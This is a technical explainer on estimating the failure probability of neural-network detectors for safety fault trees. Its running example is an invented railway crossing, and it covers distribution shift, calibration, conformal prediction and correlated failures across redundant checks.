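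For the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet replications, R² was above 0.99. The tests on WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts taken from real applications, are more relevant to a railway. In one, researchers trained classifiers on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 to 2018, measuring accuracy in the region of the world where it was lowest. R² was 0.984. In another, the classifiers identified animals in photographs from automatic cameras, and the test photographs came from cameras at new locations with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. This is much like installing a crossing detector at another crossing. R² was only 0.54 for networks trained from scratch and 0.88 for networks first trained on ImageNet.

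When the fit is close, the network that does better in the test usually also does better in the field. The two accuracies can still differ, and in these experiments they usually did. To estimate field accuracy from the line, a developer must first fit the line by testing several networks on labelled field images. The developer could instead test the new network on those images. The line therefore helps in choosing between networks but adds little to the failure estimate for a fault tree.

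Older theory bounds the error in the field without needing labels from it. Test and field accuracy can't differ by more than a suitable distance between the two distributions, such as the total variation, which is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set of inputs. If the night-time share of obstructions at the crossing rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.3. The bound on the miss rate is then 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.35, which is correct but too loose to be much use, since the true figure is 0.095.

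In some of the experiments by Miller and colleagues, test accuracy barely predicted accuracy in the field. One WILDS task is to detect tumours in images of breast tissue. Its field data come from a hospital that supplied no training images, and which stains and photographs its samples differently. Among networks with 95 per cent accuracy on the ordinary test images, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, which is chance level, to 95 per cent. Averaging over ten training runs didn't remove the variation, nor did pretraining on ImageNet. Training on artificially varied images reduced it considerably.

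The networks in that experiment had learned different ways of solving the same task, but the differences did not show up in the ordinary test. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. Two detectors with the same test error may therefore need quite different failure probabilities in a fault tree, and retraining a detector can change its field error even when its test error stays the same.

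Higher test accuracy can even go with lower accuracy in the field. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features that a network can use to fit them, are enough to produce this negative correlation. A developer who picks the version with the best test score would then tend to pick one that does worse in the field.

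The networks in the large comparisons date from 2021 or earlier, and current ones are far more accurate. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, two versions of CLIP, a network that learns from images and their descriptions, lost slightly less accuracy than other networks of similar accuracy, an early sign that broader training helps. But in 2025 the National Academies still described learning algorithms as breaking down when the distribution changes, a change it considers inevitable in real applications. The drops measured in older networks can't serve as correction factors for a network trained in 2026, but they also give no reason to assume that its drop is zero.

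### Labelling images from the place of use

The most direct fix is to test the network on images from the field. The railway could mount the camera a year before the detector controls any signal and have people label a random sample of the images it records. Recording for the full year would include snow, which a recording made only from spring to autumn would leave out.

At the crossing, though, a random sample would consist almost entirely of empty track. Of the 7,300 images recorded before trains in a year, about 12 would show an obstruction, and the network would miss about one of those. Checking only the images that triggered an alarm would not reveal the miss, because it would be among the other 7,170 or so. Someone would have to check those too, or find the obstruction through a separate record, such as train drivers' reports. Even then, the railway would need recordings from many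 similar crossings to estimate the miss rate with any precision.

Where errors are less rare, testers can label fewer images by choosing carefully which ones to label. Dong and colleagues mention two ways to do this. Li and colleagues divide the field data into strata using information from the network. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo favour images that the network has probably got wrong, and correct for this to keep the accuracy estimate unbiased.

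An invented example shows how this can work. A network has classified 10,000 field images and is unsure about 1,000 of them, and the testers can afford 500 labels. They label 300 of the doubtful images and find 90 errors, then label 200 of the others and find one. The estimated error is

0.1 × 90/300 + 0.9 × 1/200 = 0.0345.

A simple random sample would need about 1,200 labels for the same precision. The unweighted share of errors among the labelled images, 91/500 = 0.18, is five times too high, so the testers need to record how they chose the images. If the network's confidence is a poor predictor of its errors, the weighted estimate is less precise but still unbiased, provided that the testers also draw at random from the high-confidence images.

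### Estimating error without labels

Unlabelled field images cost almost nothing, but developers cannot estimate the field error from them alone without further assumptions. For example, two crossings might have cameras that deliver exactly the same images, while the second track is disused at one crossing and open at the other. The correct answers then differ whenever a car stands on that track. The network gives the same answers with the same confidence scores at both crossings, so any calculation from the images and the answers must give the same estimate for both, although the true error rates differ.

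An assumption about what has changed can make an estimate possible. Suppose only the share of blocked images, π, differs from the test, while the miss rate m and the false alarm rate f stay the same. The share of field images that the network labels "blocked" is then

q = π × (1 − m) + (1 − π) × f,

and solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (1 − m − f).

If the network labels 3 per cent of the field images "blocked", and m and f are 0.05 and 0.0167 as in the test, then π is about 0.0143. The developers can then calculate a field error of 0.0171 without labelling any field images themselves.

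This doesn't help with the crossing's fault tree, because the calculation starts from the miss rate that the analyst wants to check. The share of "blocked" answers would also be 3 per cent if the miss rate were 0.10 and 1.51 per cent of the images were blocked, or if the miss rate were 0.5 and 2.76 per cent were blocked. The analyst therefore can't work out the miss rate from that share alone.

Other methods depend on other assumptions. For example, averaging the network's confidence scores over the field images relies on the scores being as trustworthy there as in the test. To check any of these assumptions at the crossing, the developers would need at least some labelled field images.

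### Dividing the inputs into cells

Dong and colleagues combine labelled test data with an estimate of the operational profile, which doesn't require labels. Their reliability model extends an earlier version from *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021). The model is easiest to follow on the Siemens challenge described earlier, in which a network assigns one of two labels to each point in a square.

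The researchers first divided the square into cells small enough that all points in a cell should have the same correct label. They estimated the maximum cell width as 0.004013 from the closest points with different labels, so they made the cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

The next step is to estimate how often an input will fall into each cell during use. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a smooth bump on every recorded point and adding up the bumps. Because this step needs only the inputs, a developer could use unlabelled images from the field.

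In the third step they draw random points within each cell and count how many the network gets wrong. If the cell contains a labelled point, they take that point's label as the correct answer for the whole cell. If it contains points with different labels, they assume the network always fails there. Many cells contain no labelled point, and for these they take the network's majority answer as correct.

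Finally they add up the cells. If Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls into cell i and λᵢ is the network's error rate in that cell, the failure probability is

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ.

This is the formula for field error again, with tens of thousands of tiny strata.

This calculation produced the 0.0049 already given for the Siemens points. A plain average over the cells gave 0.0030. The weighted figure is higher because the network makes most of its errors near the boundary between the two labels, where inputs are also most common.

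Both figures are well below the test error of 0.018. The researchers attribute the gap to the network's robustness, its tendency to give the same answer to slightly altered inputs. But the gap is harder to explain than that, because the model assumes that the data represent the operational profile. If the test points represent it too, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the same failure probability, and the two should differ only by chance. Two steps could make the model's result too low. The model takes the correct label in empty cells from the network itself. It also smooths over a width of 0.2, fifty times that of a cell, and this smoothing moves some probability from the crowded boundary into regions that are easy to classify.

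Dong and colleagues give a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5 per cent upper bound of 0.004899, but their formula gives a bound of about 0.0088 for that variance. The published bound is correct only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. The figures for two other sets of points show the same discrepancy.

Images are a much bigger problem, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. Each of the underwater robot's images has 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 196,608 numbers. Splitting each number's range in half would give 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells. The researchers therefore train a second network to compress each image into a few numbers (eight for the robot) and estimate the operational profile in this compressed form. They then examine only a limited number of cells.

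Zhao and colleagues did this for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for CIFAR-10, and examined only the cells they estimated to be most common in use:

| Data | Cells examined | Test error | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 62,500 (all) | 0.018 | 0.0049 |
| MNIST | 170,000 | 0.0235 | 0.0365 |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 0.0853 | 0.2344 |

At nearly seven seconds a cell, examining CIFAR-10's cells one at a time would take about 43 hours. The estimate is higher than the test error for both image collections, by a factor of 2.7 for CIFAR-10. This is probably because the model counts errors on randomly altered copies of the images and assumes that every alteration within a cell is equally likely. A real camera doesn't produce such alterations with equal probability, though this may be a fair way to test robustness. The estimates also come without a variance or a confidence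 bound.

Dong and colleagues later applied the extended version to the simulated underwater robot and to a real ground robot that recognises five traffic signs. In both cases the estimate stabilised as they examined more cells, which shows that they had sampled enough cells but not that the estimate was correct. The estimates also reflected a trade-off that a robustness test alone would not show. Training on deliberately altered images improved the underwater robot's estimated reliability. For the ground robot, the same kind of training reduced the average precision on ordinary test images from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the estimated reliability got worse.

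The approach makes sense when the field has a different mix of known conditions, because new field images can update the weights while the old labels remain in use. It fails for conditions missing from the data, where it dangerously overestimates reliability. For example, an image of a cow on the rails would lie in an empty cell. If the network answers "clear" for most images in that cell, the model treats "clear" as correct and rates the network as reliable. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where a network performs very badly. They suggest paying people to label such cells, though someone would first have to identify them.

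### Adding the conditions that the test lacks

Developers can also look for conditions missing from the test set before the system goes into use. Sahu and Carlan (2024) propose a process for this in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, published in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club. Developers choose a measure of the test data's quality, such as how many combinations of weather and lighting it covers, and collect more images where the data falls short. They then check whether the network does worse on the new images, which would reveal a weakness, and repeat the process with another measure.

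Researchers tried the process on a network that recognises stop signs. The network missed 3.33 per cent of the signs in the original German traffic sign images. The test images had no snow, so the researchers added artificial snow to them, and the network then missed 32.6 per cent.

The second network marks the pixels that belong to railway track and other objects in pictures taken from the front of trains and trams. Its score is the area that both the network and the human labellers marked, divided by the area that either marked, averaged over the types of object. Adding artificial fog reduced the score from 57.7 to 43.9 per cent, and adding random noise to the pixels reduced it to below 5 per cent. This score can't go into a fault tree, because it doesn't give the probability that the network overlooks the track on any one occasion.

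Sahu and Carlan counted how many pairs of labels, such as two kinds of object, occurred together in at least one picture in the railway test set, and found 712 of 714 possible pairs. Fog was not on their list of labels, so its absence could not lower the count. Such a count can reveal gaps among the listed conditions, but it is not evidence that the list is complete. Because a single picture is enough for a pair to count, it is also not evidence that the test set contains the conditions in realistic proportions.

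Like a balanced test set, the enlarged one no longer gives the field error directly. If snow affects one stop sign in twenty, the formula for field error gives

0.95 × 0.0333 + 0.05 × 0.326 = 0.048.

That is about 1.4 times the original miss rate, so leaving out snow would have made the fault tree too optimistic.

The 0.326 is uncertain because the snow was artificial. Sahu and Carlan added it because they lacked the resources to collect real images, and they leave open whether artificial images can replace real ones. Artificial snow may hide more of a sign than real snow usually does, or it may lack the glare and wet lens of a real snowfall. The developers could find out which by testing the network on a few hundred photographs of real stop signs in snow, which would also give them a miss rate they could defend.

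## Can the network's confidence score serve as the probability?

Real photographs of snow are expensive to collect and label, but a network produces a confidence score with every answer at no extra cost, both in testing and in the field. An analyst might therefore enter one minus the score in the fault tree as the failure probability, either averaged over many images or updated live for each new image.

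Suppose the network at the invented crossing has an average score of 0.99 on the 10,000 test images, but an accuracy of 0.98. Subtracting the average score from 1 would give a fault tree entry of 0.01, half the test error, and the predicted accidents would fall from 0.024 to 0.012 a year. The correct entry, the miss rate, gives 0.060 accidents a year.

### How a network produces its score

A classifier first computes one number for each label, called a logit. The softmax formula then turns the logits into scores:

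score of label k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j),

where z_k is the logit of label k and the sum runs over all the labels. The network answers with the label that has the highest score, and developers treat that score as its confidence. At the crossing, logits of 4.6 for "clear" and 0 for "blocked" give "clear" a score of 0.99.

The softmax formula turns any set of numbers into positive scores that add up to one, so the scores can look like probabilities without measuring how often anything happens. For example, the heights of two people in metres, 1.9 and 1.6, would give scores of 0.57 and 0.43.

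The way networks are trained gives some reason to expect their scores to match the true frequencies. Training usually penalises the network by −ln(score of the correct label) on each image, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that the expected penalty is lowest when the scores equal those frequencies. However, training uses a limited set of images, and a large network can learn to label nearly all of them correctly. After that, the main way to reduce the penalty is to raise the scores of the correct labels. Raising a score from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the penalty on an image from 0.010 to 0.001. The scores on new images tend to rise too, even if the network gets no more of them right. In one training run, Guo and colleagues saw the error on new images fall from 29 to 27 per cent while the average penalty on them rose.

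### Comparing scores with frequencies

A network is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, 80 per cent of the answers with a score of 0.8 should be correct. To check this, testers sort labelled images into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against score, and a calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal.

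For the crossing, invented bins that fit the average score of 0.99 might look like this:

| Score | Images | Average score | Accuracy | Errors implied by the scores | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 800 | 0.95 | 0.9125 | 40 | 70 |
| Above 0.99 | 9,000 | 0.9989 | 0.9922 | 10 | 70 |

The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It averages the gaps between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

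ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|.

The expected calibration error here is 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.0375 + 0.9 × 0.0067 = 0.010. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, 0.05, which occurs in the lowest bin.

Both measures use differences, but a fault tree multiplies its entries, so an analyst should look at ratios. In the lowest bin, the network makes 1.2 times as many errors as the scores imply. In the highest bin, it makes seven times as many, even though the difference there is the smallest. Errors in the highest bin also matter most in practice, because a railway that relied on the scores would act on those answers without a second check.

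The ECE is only an estimate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that wide bins can hide errors that cancel out, while bins with few images inflate the ECE. In one of their comparisons, changing the number of bins reversed the relationship between accuracy and calibration.

### What researchers have measured

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were generally overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images of a hundred kinds of object, a network with 110 layers had an ECE of 0.165, compared with 0.049 for an older network with five layers. A similar deep network had an ECE of only 0.0044 on photographs of house numbers. But its test error was also low, at 0.0198, and they note that the ratio of ECE to test error was similar to that on other data. The average score can differ from the accuracy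 by at most the ECE, so using one minus the average score as the fault tree entry would give a value between about 0.015 and 0.024 for this network.

Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number T before the softmax step. Developers choose the T that minimises the penalty on labelled images kept out of training. Dividing by T keeps the logits in the same order, so the network's answers don't change. With T = 1.18, a score of 0.99 at the crossing would become 0.98. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the deep network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. A more flexible correction with thousands of adjustable numbers fitted the held-out images too closely and raised the ECE to 0.255.

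On images like those used to choose T, however, the corrected average score roughly matches the test error, which the developers could already calculate from the same labels. They would learn something new from the average only if the scores stayed calibrated on unlabelled images from the field.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this by distorting CIFAR-10 images in 80 ways, with effects such as blur at five strengths. They compared a plain network, the same kind of network after temperature scaling, and an ensemble, which averages the scores of ten separately trained networks:

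| Method | ECE exceeded by three quarters of the distortions | Median ECE | ECE exceeded by a quarter of the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images but lost much of its benefit under strong distortion. Ensembles did better, and combining five networks gave most of the improvement. When networks trained on handwritten digits were given images that weren't digits, most of the methods still produced high confidence scores.

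Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers and found that the newest designs of the time were more accurate and better calibrated, and that their calibration declined more slowly on altered images. But Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that a still newer group of networks was underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2 per cent of ImageNet images and had an ECE of 0.094. One minus its average score could therefore be as high as 0.23, compared with a test error of 0.138. An analyst who expected overconfidence from the 2017 results would have raised this estimate, which was already too high.

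Shift tends to raise scores relative to accuracy, so it brought the underconfident networks closer to calibration. On the new ImageNet test set by Recht and colleagues, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Temperature scaling could then make calibration worse, as it did for EVA, another newer network, whose ECE it increased by 0.034 under the strongest distortions. On distorted medical images of skin, calibration got worse as errors increased, even for the newer designs. Without labels from the field, a developer therefore can't be sure whether the scores are too high or too low.

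More recent measurements on a different task also show that confidence can be most misleading when it is high. Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, examined seven networks that reconstruct a scene's shape from photographs. They converted each network's confidence into an expected distance between the predicted and true positions of a point. The actual distance was typically 2.4 times as large. For one network, the factor rose from about 2 among its least confident predictions to 15 among its most confident.

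### Why a calibrated score can still hide misses

Even a perfectly calibrated score gives the chance that an answer is right, but the crossing's fault tree needs the miss rate. If the network gave every answer a score of 0.98, which is its accuracy, its ECE would be zero, yet it would still miss 5 per cent of obstructions and 17 per cent of those at night. Ovadia and colleagues similarly note that a forecast can be perfectly calibrated and give no information about the individual case.

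If the scores do vary between images, an analyst can calculate a miss rate from them. Let b(x) be the calibrated probability that image x shows an obstruction. Then

miss rate ≈ Σ b(x) over images answered "clear" / Σ b(x) over all images.

With calibrated scores at the crossing, the calculated miss rate is 50/1,000 = 0.05. If the scores on "clear" answers are too confident and imply 10 misses instead of 50, while those on "blocked" answers are right, the calculated rate drops to 10/960, or about 0.010, a fifth of the true value. Yet the scores are off by only 40 errors in 10,000 images, so the ECE is 0.004. It is this low because most test images show a clear crossing, and good calibration on them outweighs bad calibration on the obstructions.

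Calibration also depends on how common obstructions are. If every "clear" answer had the same score, calibrating that score on the test set would put the chance of a wrong answer at 50/8,900, or 0.0056. In use, the network gives about 7,170 "clear" answers a year, of which 0.6 are wrong, so the chance is 0.00008. The score would overstate the chance of error by a factor of 67, even though the miss rate is the same. The analyst can correct for this using the known frequencies of obstructions in the test set and in use, if nothing else has changed.

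For a live entry in the fault tree, b(x) is the chance that the crossing on the screen is blocked now, so it replaces both the rate of 12 obstructions a year and the miss rate. Multiplying it by the chance that the signaller overlooks the obstruction gives the risk to the next train. But a score of 0.99 describes the average over all images that receive that score, and the network may be much less reliable on a few of them, such as images of cyclists in the rain.

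Many detectors provide even less than this. They draw a box around each object they find and score each box, rather than labelling the whole image. As *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains, an object the detector misses has no score. Calibration measures for such detectors, including the one in *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), therefore compare the scores with precision, the share of reported objects that are really there.

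A detector's precision can stay high while it misses a much larger share of objects. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports tests of detectors trained only on clear daytime street scenes. One of them, YOLOv8m, had a precision for people of 0.74 on clear daytime images and 0.78 on night images from another collection, but the share of people it missed rose from 0.46 to 0.68. Its confidence scores could have matched its precision on both sets of images and still not shown the increase in misses.

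*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) treats this gap as a major safety problem and proposes a detector that also estimates the probability that an area is empty. The detector estimates the density of object centres across the image. If the density adds up to Λ expected objects in an area, the probability that the area contains no object centre is e^(−Λ). For example, if 0.01 objects are expected on the rails, the probability that no object is centred there is 0.99. The paper reports good calibration on street, indoor and drone images, with detection performance comparable to that of standard detectors. A live fault tree could use this probability, but it would still need checking at the crossing itself.

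### Recalibrating on field images

The railway could label images from the crossing and use them to recalibrate the scores, but it could also estimate the miss rate directly from the same labels. Very high scores are also hard to verify. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30,000 images with scores near 0.9999, with no errors among them, to support an error rate below 0.0001 for that group.

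A correction that works on average can also fail in a particular place. Deng and colleagues corrected their networks' confidence with two constants for each combination of network and dataset. Even when they fitted the constants without the target dataset, the typical error in the expected distance fell from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 1.35. When they fitted the constants to the dataset itself, the predicted ranges contained the right share of errors over the whole dataset, but the share was off by more than five percentage points in two thirds of the individual scenes not used in the fitting. A railway that fitted one correction for a hundred crossings could have the same problem.

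### Handing over doubtful images

A score can be useful without being a probability if the network tends to give lower scores to images it gets wrong. The railway can then set a threshold and have the network abstain below it, leaving the decision to someone or something else. The event "detector misses the obstruction" becomes two events, "wrong and accepted" and "handed over". The analyst estimates both by counting test images, so the scores don't need to be calibrated.

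Suppose the threshold at the crossing is 0.99. From the table of bins, 1,000 of the 10,000 test images fall below it. Let 150 of these show an obstruction, including 35 of the 50 that the network misses. For an obstruction, the probability of "wrong and accepted" is then 15/1,000 = 0.015 and that of "handed over" is 150/1,000 = 0.15. The predicted accidents depend on what happens after the hand-over:

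| Treatment of images below the threshold | Calculation | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| Network decides, as before | 12 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.060 |
| Signaller decides alone | 12 × (0.015 + 0.15) × 0.1 | 0.198 |
| Train waits until someone has inspected the crossing | 12 × 0.015 × 0.1 | 0.018 |

Handing over to the signaller more than triples the predicted accidents. The network had detected 115 of the 150 obstructions and would have stopped the train, but now a signaller who overlooks one obstruction in ten makes the decision. Stopping the train is much safer if the inspection always finds the obstruction, but 850 of the 9,000 images of clear track also fall below the threshold, so the railway would have to make nearly 700 unnecessary inspections a year.

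A road vehicle may have no safe way to wait when its network abstains. Yuhas and Easwaran left abstention out of their braking system because the car must act even when it rejects an image, if only by continuing as before. Where abstention is possible, accuracy may still matter more than calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks, one with an error rate 0.08 lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. They assigned penalties to errors and abstentions, and the more accurate network had the lower total penalty as long as it abstained on no more than 70 per cent of images.

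Errors made with high confidence remain in the "wrong and accepted" event. If the network answers "clear" with a score of 0.999 when a cow is on the rails, the answer will pass any practical threshold, and the measured test error will not include this kind of mistake if the test set has no cows.

### Attaching error rates to conditions

An uncertainty wrapper is a second program around the network that estimates the network's error rate in the current conditions. It groups inputs by conditions it can observe, such as darkness or rain, and uses labelled test images to calculate an upper bound on the error rate in each group. It also checks whether an input lies outside the conditions its test data covers.

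With the invented test results, one-sided 95 per cent bounds on the miss rate are 0.030 by day and 0.22 at night. The crossing's tree can use them in separate branches:

12 × (0.8 × 0.030 + 0.2 × 0.22) × 0.1 = 0.082 accidents a year.

Both bounds hold simultaneously with at least 90 per cent confidence, provided the test images represent the obstructions in each group. These are ordinary error rates for strata, so a wrapper based on them has the same problems with small groups and unrecorded conditions. But it gives the analyst a probability with a stated confidence, which a softmax score does not.

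### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction calculates the confidence threshold that matches the error rate the railway will accept. The network then outputs a set of labels that should contain the correct one. At the crossing, the set can contain "clear", "blocked" or both, and the train stops whenever the set includes "blocked".

To limit misses to α = 0.01, the developers take n = 1,000 labelled obstructions not used for training and compute a nonconformity score for each, which is one minus the network's score for "blocked". They sort these values from lowest to highest and choose the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, here the 991st. The prediction set for a new image includes "blocked" if the nonconformity score for "blocked" on that image is no higher than the chosen value. Under this rule, "blocked" would have been left out of the sets for nine of the 1,000 obstructions.

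*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies the method to a robot that might spill a bottle. It likewise calibrates on the dangerous cases, the movements that caused a spill, to decide when a fallback controller should take over.

If the new obstruction and the 1,000 calibration obstructions are exchangeable (any order of them is equally likely), the new one has at most a 0.01 chance of exceeding the threshold. This holds even if the network's scores are badly calibrated, though with a poor network the threshold would cause many false alarms. A fault tree can use the 0.01 as the probability that the detector fails to stop the train for an obstruction, which gives 12 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.012 accidents a year.

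Exchangeability fails if the obstructions in the field differ from those in the calibration set. The guarantee is also an average over all obstructions. If the overall miss rate is 0.01, a fifth of obstructions occur at night, and every miss is among those, the miss rate at night is 0.05. At a crossing where half the obstructions occur at night, the overall rate would then be 0.025. The Mondrian variant sets a separate threshold for each group. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) considers it the most relevant extension for safety, and *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) lists it as a remedy for unequal performance between groups. The Mondrian variant cannot give a guarantee for each individual image.

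The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found that conformal failure predictors met the required bound on average, but many individual ones did not. At the crossing, about 46 per cent of calibration sets of 1,000 obstructions would produce a threshold with a true miss rate above 0.01. Developers who want 95 per cent confidence that their installed threshold's miss rate is no higher than 0.01 can let at most four of the 1,000 obstructions through, not nine.

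That stricter choice gives the kind of statement described in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023): with probability above 1 − δ, the error rate under the operational profile is at most ε. An analyst can enter ε as an upper bound and record δ beside it.

The railway's target for the crossing is a failure probability of about 0.00083 per demand. To meet it, conformal prediction needs at least 1,199 calibration obstructions for the average guarantee, or about 3,600 for 95 per cent confidence, as with the rule of three. With fewer than 1,199, it can meet the target only by including "blocked" in every set, which would stop every train.

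## Can error rates be multiplied across frames, channels and safeguards?

Showing that a single detector misses fewer than 0.08% of obstructions takes thousands of test cases, so designers often combine several weaker checks instead, by having the system process more images, adding cameras or keeping a person watching. A fault tree joins these checks with an AND gate, and multiplying their error rates quickly gives a very small number. The multiplication is correct only if the checks fail independently, and an analyst can't tell from their test error rates whether they do.

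Take two networks that each miss 50 of the same 1,000 obstructions. They may miss the same 50, or have no miss in common. The probability that both miss an obstruction could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.05, while multiplication gives 0.0025. If e₁(x) and e₂(x) mark the two networks' errors with a 1, as in the formula for the failure probability, then

P(both err) = Σ P(x) × e₁(x) × e₂(x) = p₁ × p₂ + covariance of the errors.

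The covariance is positive when the networks tend to err on the same inputs. Each network's test error is an average over inputs, so it does not show which inputs caused the errors.

### Twelve images of one sign

With Pai's twelve-image rule, a miss rate of 0.1 per image gives a failure probability of about 0.00005 if the images are independent, but 0.1 if the network always misses all twelve or none.

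The truth probably lies between these figures. The aircraft moves only about a metre and a half between images, so the lighting, the angle and any dirt on the lens hardly change. If the sun stands low behind the sign on one approach in 100 and the network misses 90 per cent of the images there, but 9.2 per cent on the others, its average miss rate is still 0.1. But nearly all the approaches into the sun would end without a confirmed sign, so the failure probability would be about 0.01, fifty times Pai's budget of 0.0002. It would stay within the budget only if such approaches were rarer than about one in 6,700.

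The 26,393 images that Pai asks for would make up only about 2,200 approaches. By the rule of three, testers would need 15,000 approaches (180,000 images) with no unconfirmed signs to support the 0.0002 figure directly.

A slightly different image sometimes helps. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment in which Ammann and Knight took programs that had failed on some input and reran them on a slightly altered one. The second run failed between 0 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the fault.

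Because the range is so wide, the assumption about dependence can outweigh everything else in a safety calculation. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) consider a car whose tracking program loses an object after the detector misses it in nine consecutive images. Five more misses in a row lead to a crash with a stopped car ahead. They use a miss rate of about 0.23 per image and assume a stopped car every 500 metres, or 80 an hour at 40 km/h. If the misses were independent, the probability of fourteen in a row would be about one in a billion, and the car would crash about once in ten million hours. If the misses always came together, it would crash 18 times an hour. (Both figures treat each stopped car as one run of fourteen images.) Salvi and colleagues made the most cautious assumption, that every missed image leads to a crash. This avoids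 the unsafe multiplication, but the resulting bound is too high to justify putting any car on the road.

### Why difficult inputs make failures coincide

Software engineers faced the same question when they asked separate teams to write several versions of a program, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate work isn't enough. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs such teams might write that fail on input x. This is a measure of how difficult the input is. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

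P(both fail) = Σ P(x) × θ(x)² = p² + variance of θ,

where p is the average program's failure probability. The variance is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, although neither coin affects the other. Multiplying their individual probabilities would give 0.25.

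The difference can be much larger when failures are rare. In one of their hypothetical examples, 99 per cent of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest inputs cause one program in ten to fail. The average program fails with probability 0.0002. By the formula above, two programs fail together with probability 0.000006, about 150 times the result of multiplying their individual failure probabilities. An engineer using majority vote would need seventeen versions to get the failure probability below 10⁻⁹, rather than the five calculated by assuming independence.

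Voting makes failure more likely on inputs where most versions fail. If 60 per cent of the possible programs fail on some input, a vote among three fails on it with probability 0.65 and a vote among five with probability 0.68.

The same reasoning applies to networks if θ(x) is the share of the networks a developer might have trained that err on image x. Suppose the railway at the invented crossing adds a second network with the same miss rates as the first, 0.02 by day and 0.17 at night. If half the obstructions occur at night, the probability that both networks miss an obstruction is 0.5 × 0.02² + 0.5 × 0.17² = 0.0147, compared with 0.0090 from multiplying their average miss rates. Even 0.0147 is probably too low, because some night images are harder than others. The results of Recht and colleagues also fit a model in which some images are harder for every network.

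*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to versions developed by different methods, and showed that using different methods lowers the probability of simultaneous failure. The covariance between the two methods' difficulties replaces the variance, and it can be negative. For example, a thermal camera might miss an obstruction with probability 0.08 by day and 0.02 at night. It and the original network would both miss an obstruction with probability 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.17 × 0.02 = 0.0025, about half the product of their averages. Adding a sensor with different weaknesses can therefore reduce joint misses much more than adding a second network that uses the same image.

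These formulas give the average over all pairs that might have been built. A particular pair can do better or worse than that average, so somebody has to test it.

### What experiments have found

Knight and Leveson published the best-known experiment on independently written programs in 1986. According to Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, 27 programmers each wrote a program to the same requirements, and each program went through a million automated tests. Many failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded that, at least for this problem, the programs' errors were not independent.

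A second version can still be useful. Littlewood and colleagues note that several safety-critical systems, including Airbus aircraft, use diverse software, and that by 2001 nobody had reported a catastrophic failure of one caused by a software design fault. They think diversity probably helped, but too little data was public to say how much. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

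Nafreen, Bhattacharya and Fiondella, in *Architecture-based Software Reliability incorporating Fault Tolerant Machine Learning*, measured the effect for trained classifiers. They trained a small neural network and two classifiers of other kinds to predict from sensor readings when an aircraft engine would need maintenance. They then calculated the reliability of a larger system that used either one classifier or a majority vote of all three:

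| Classifier in the system | System reliability |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 73.95% |
| Naive Bayes | 69.90% |
| Neural network | 66.39% |
| Majority vote of the three | 68.48% |

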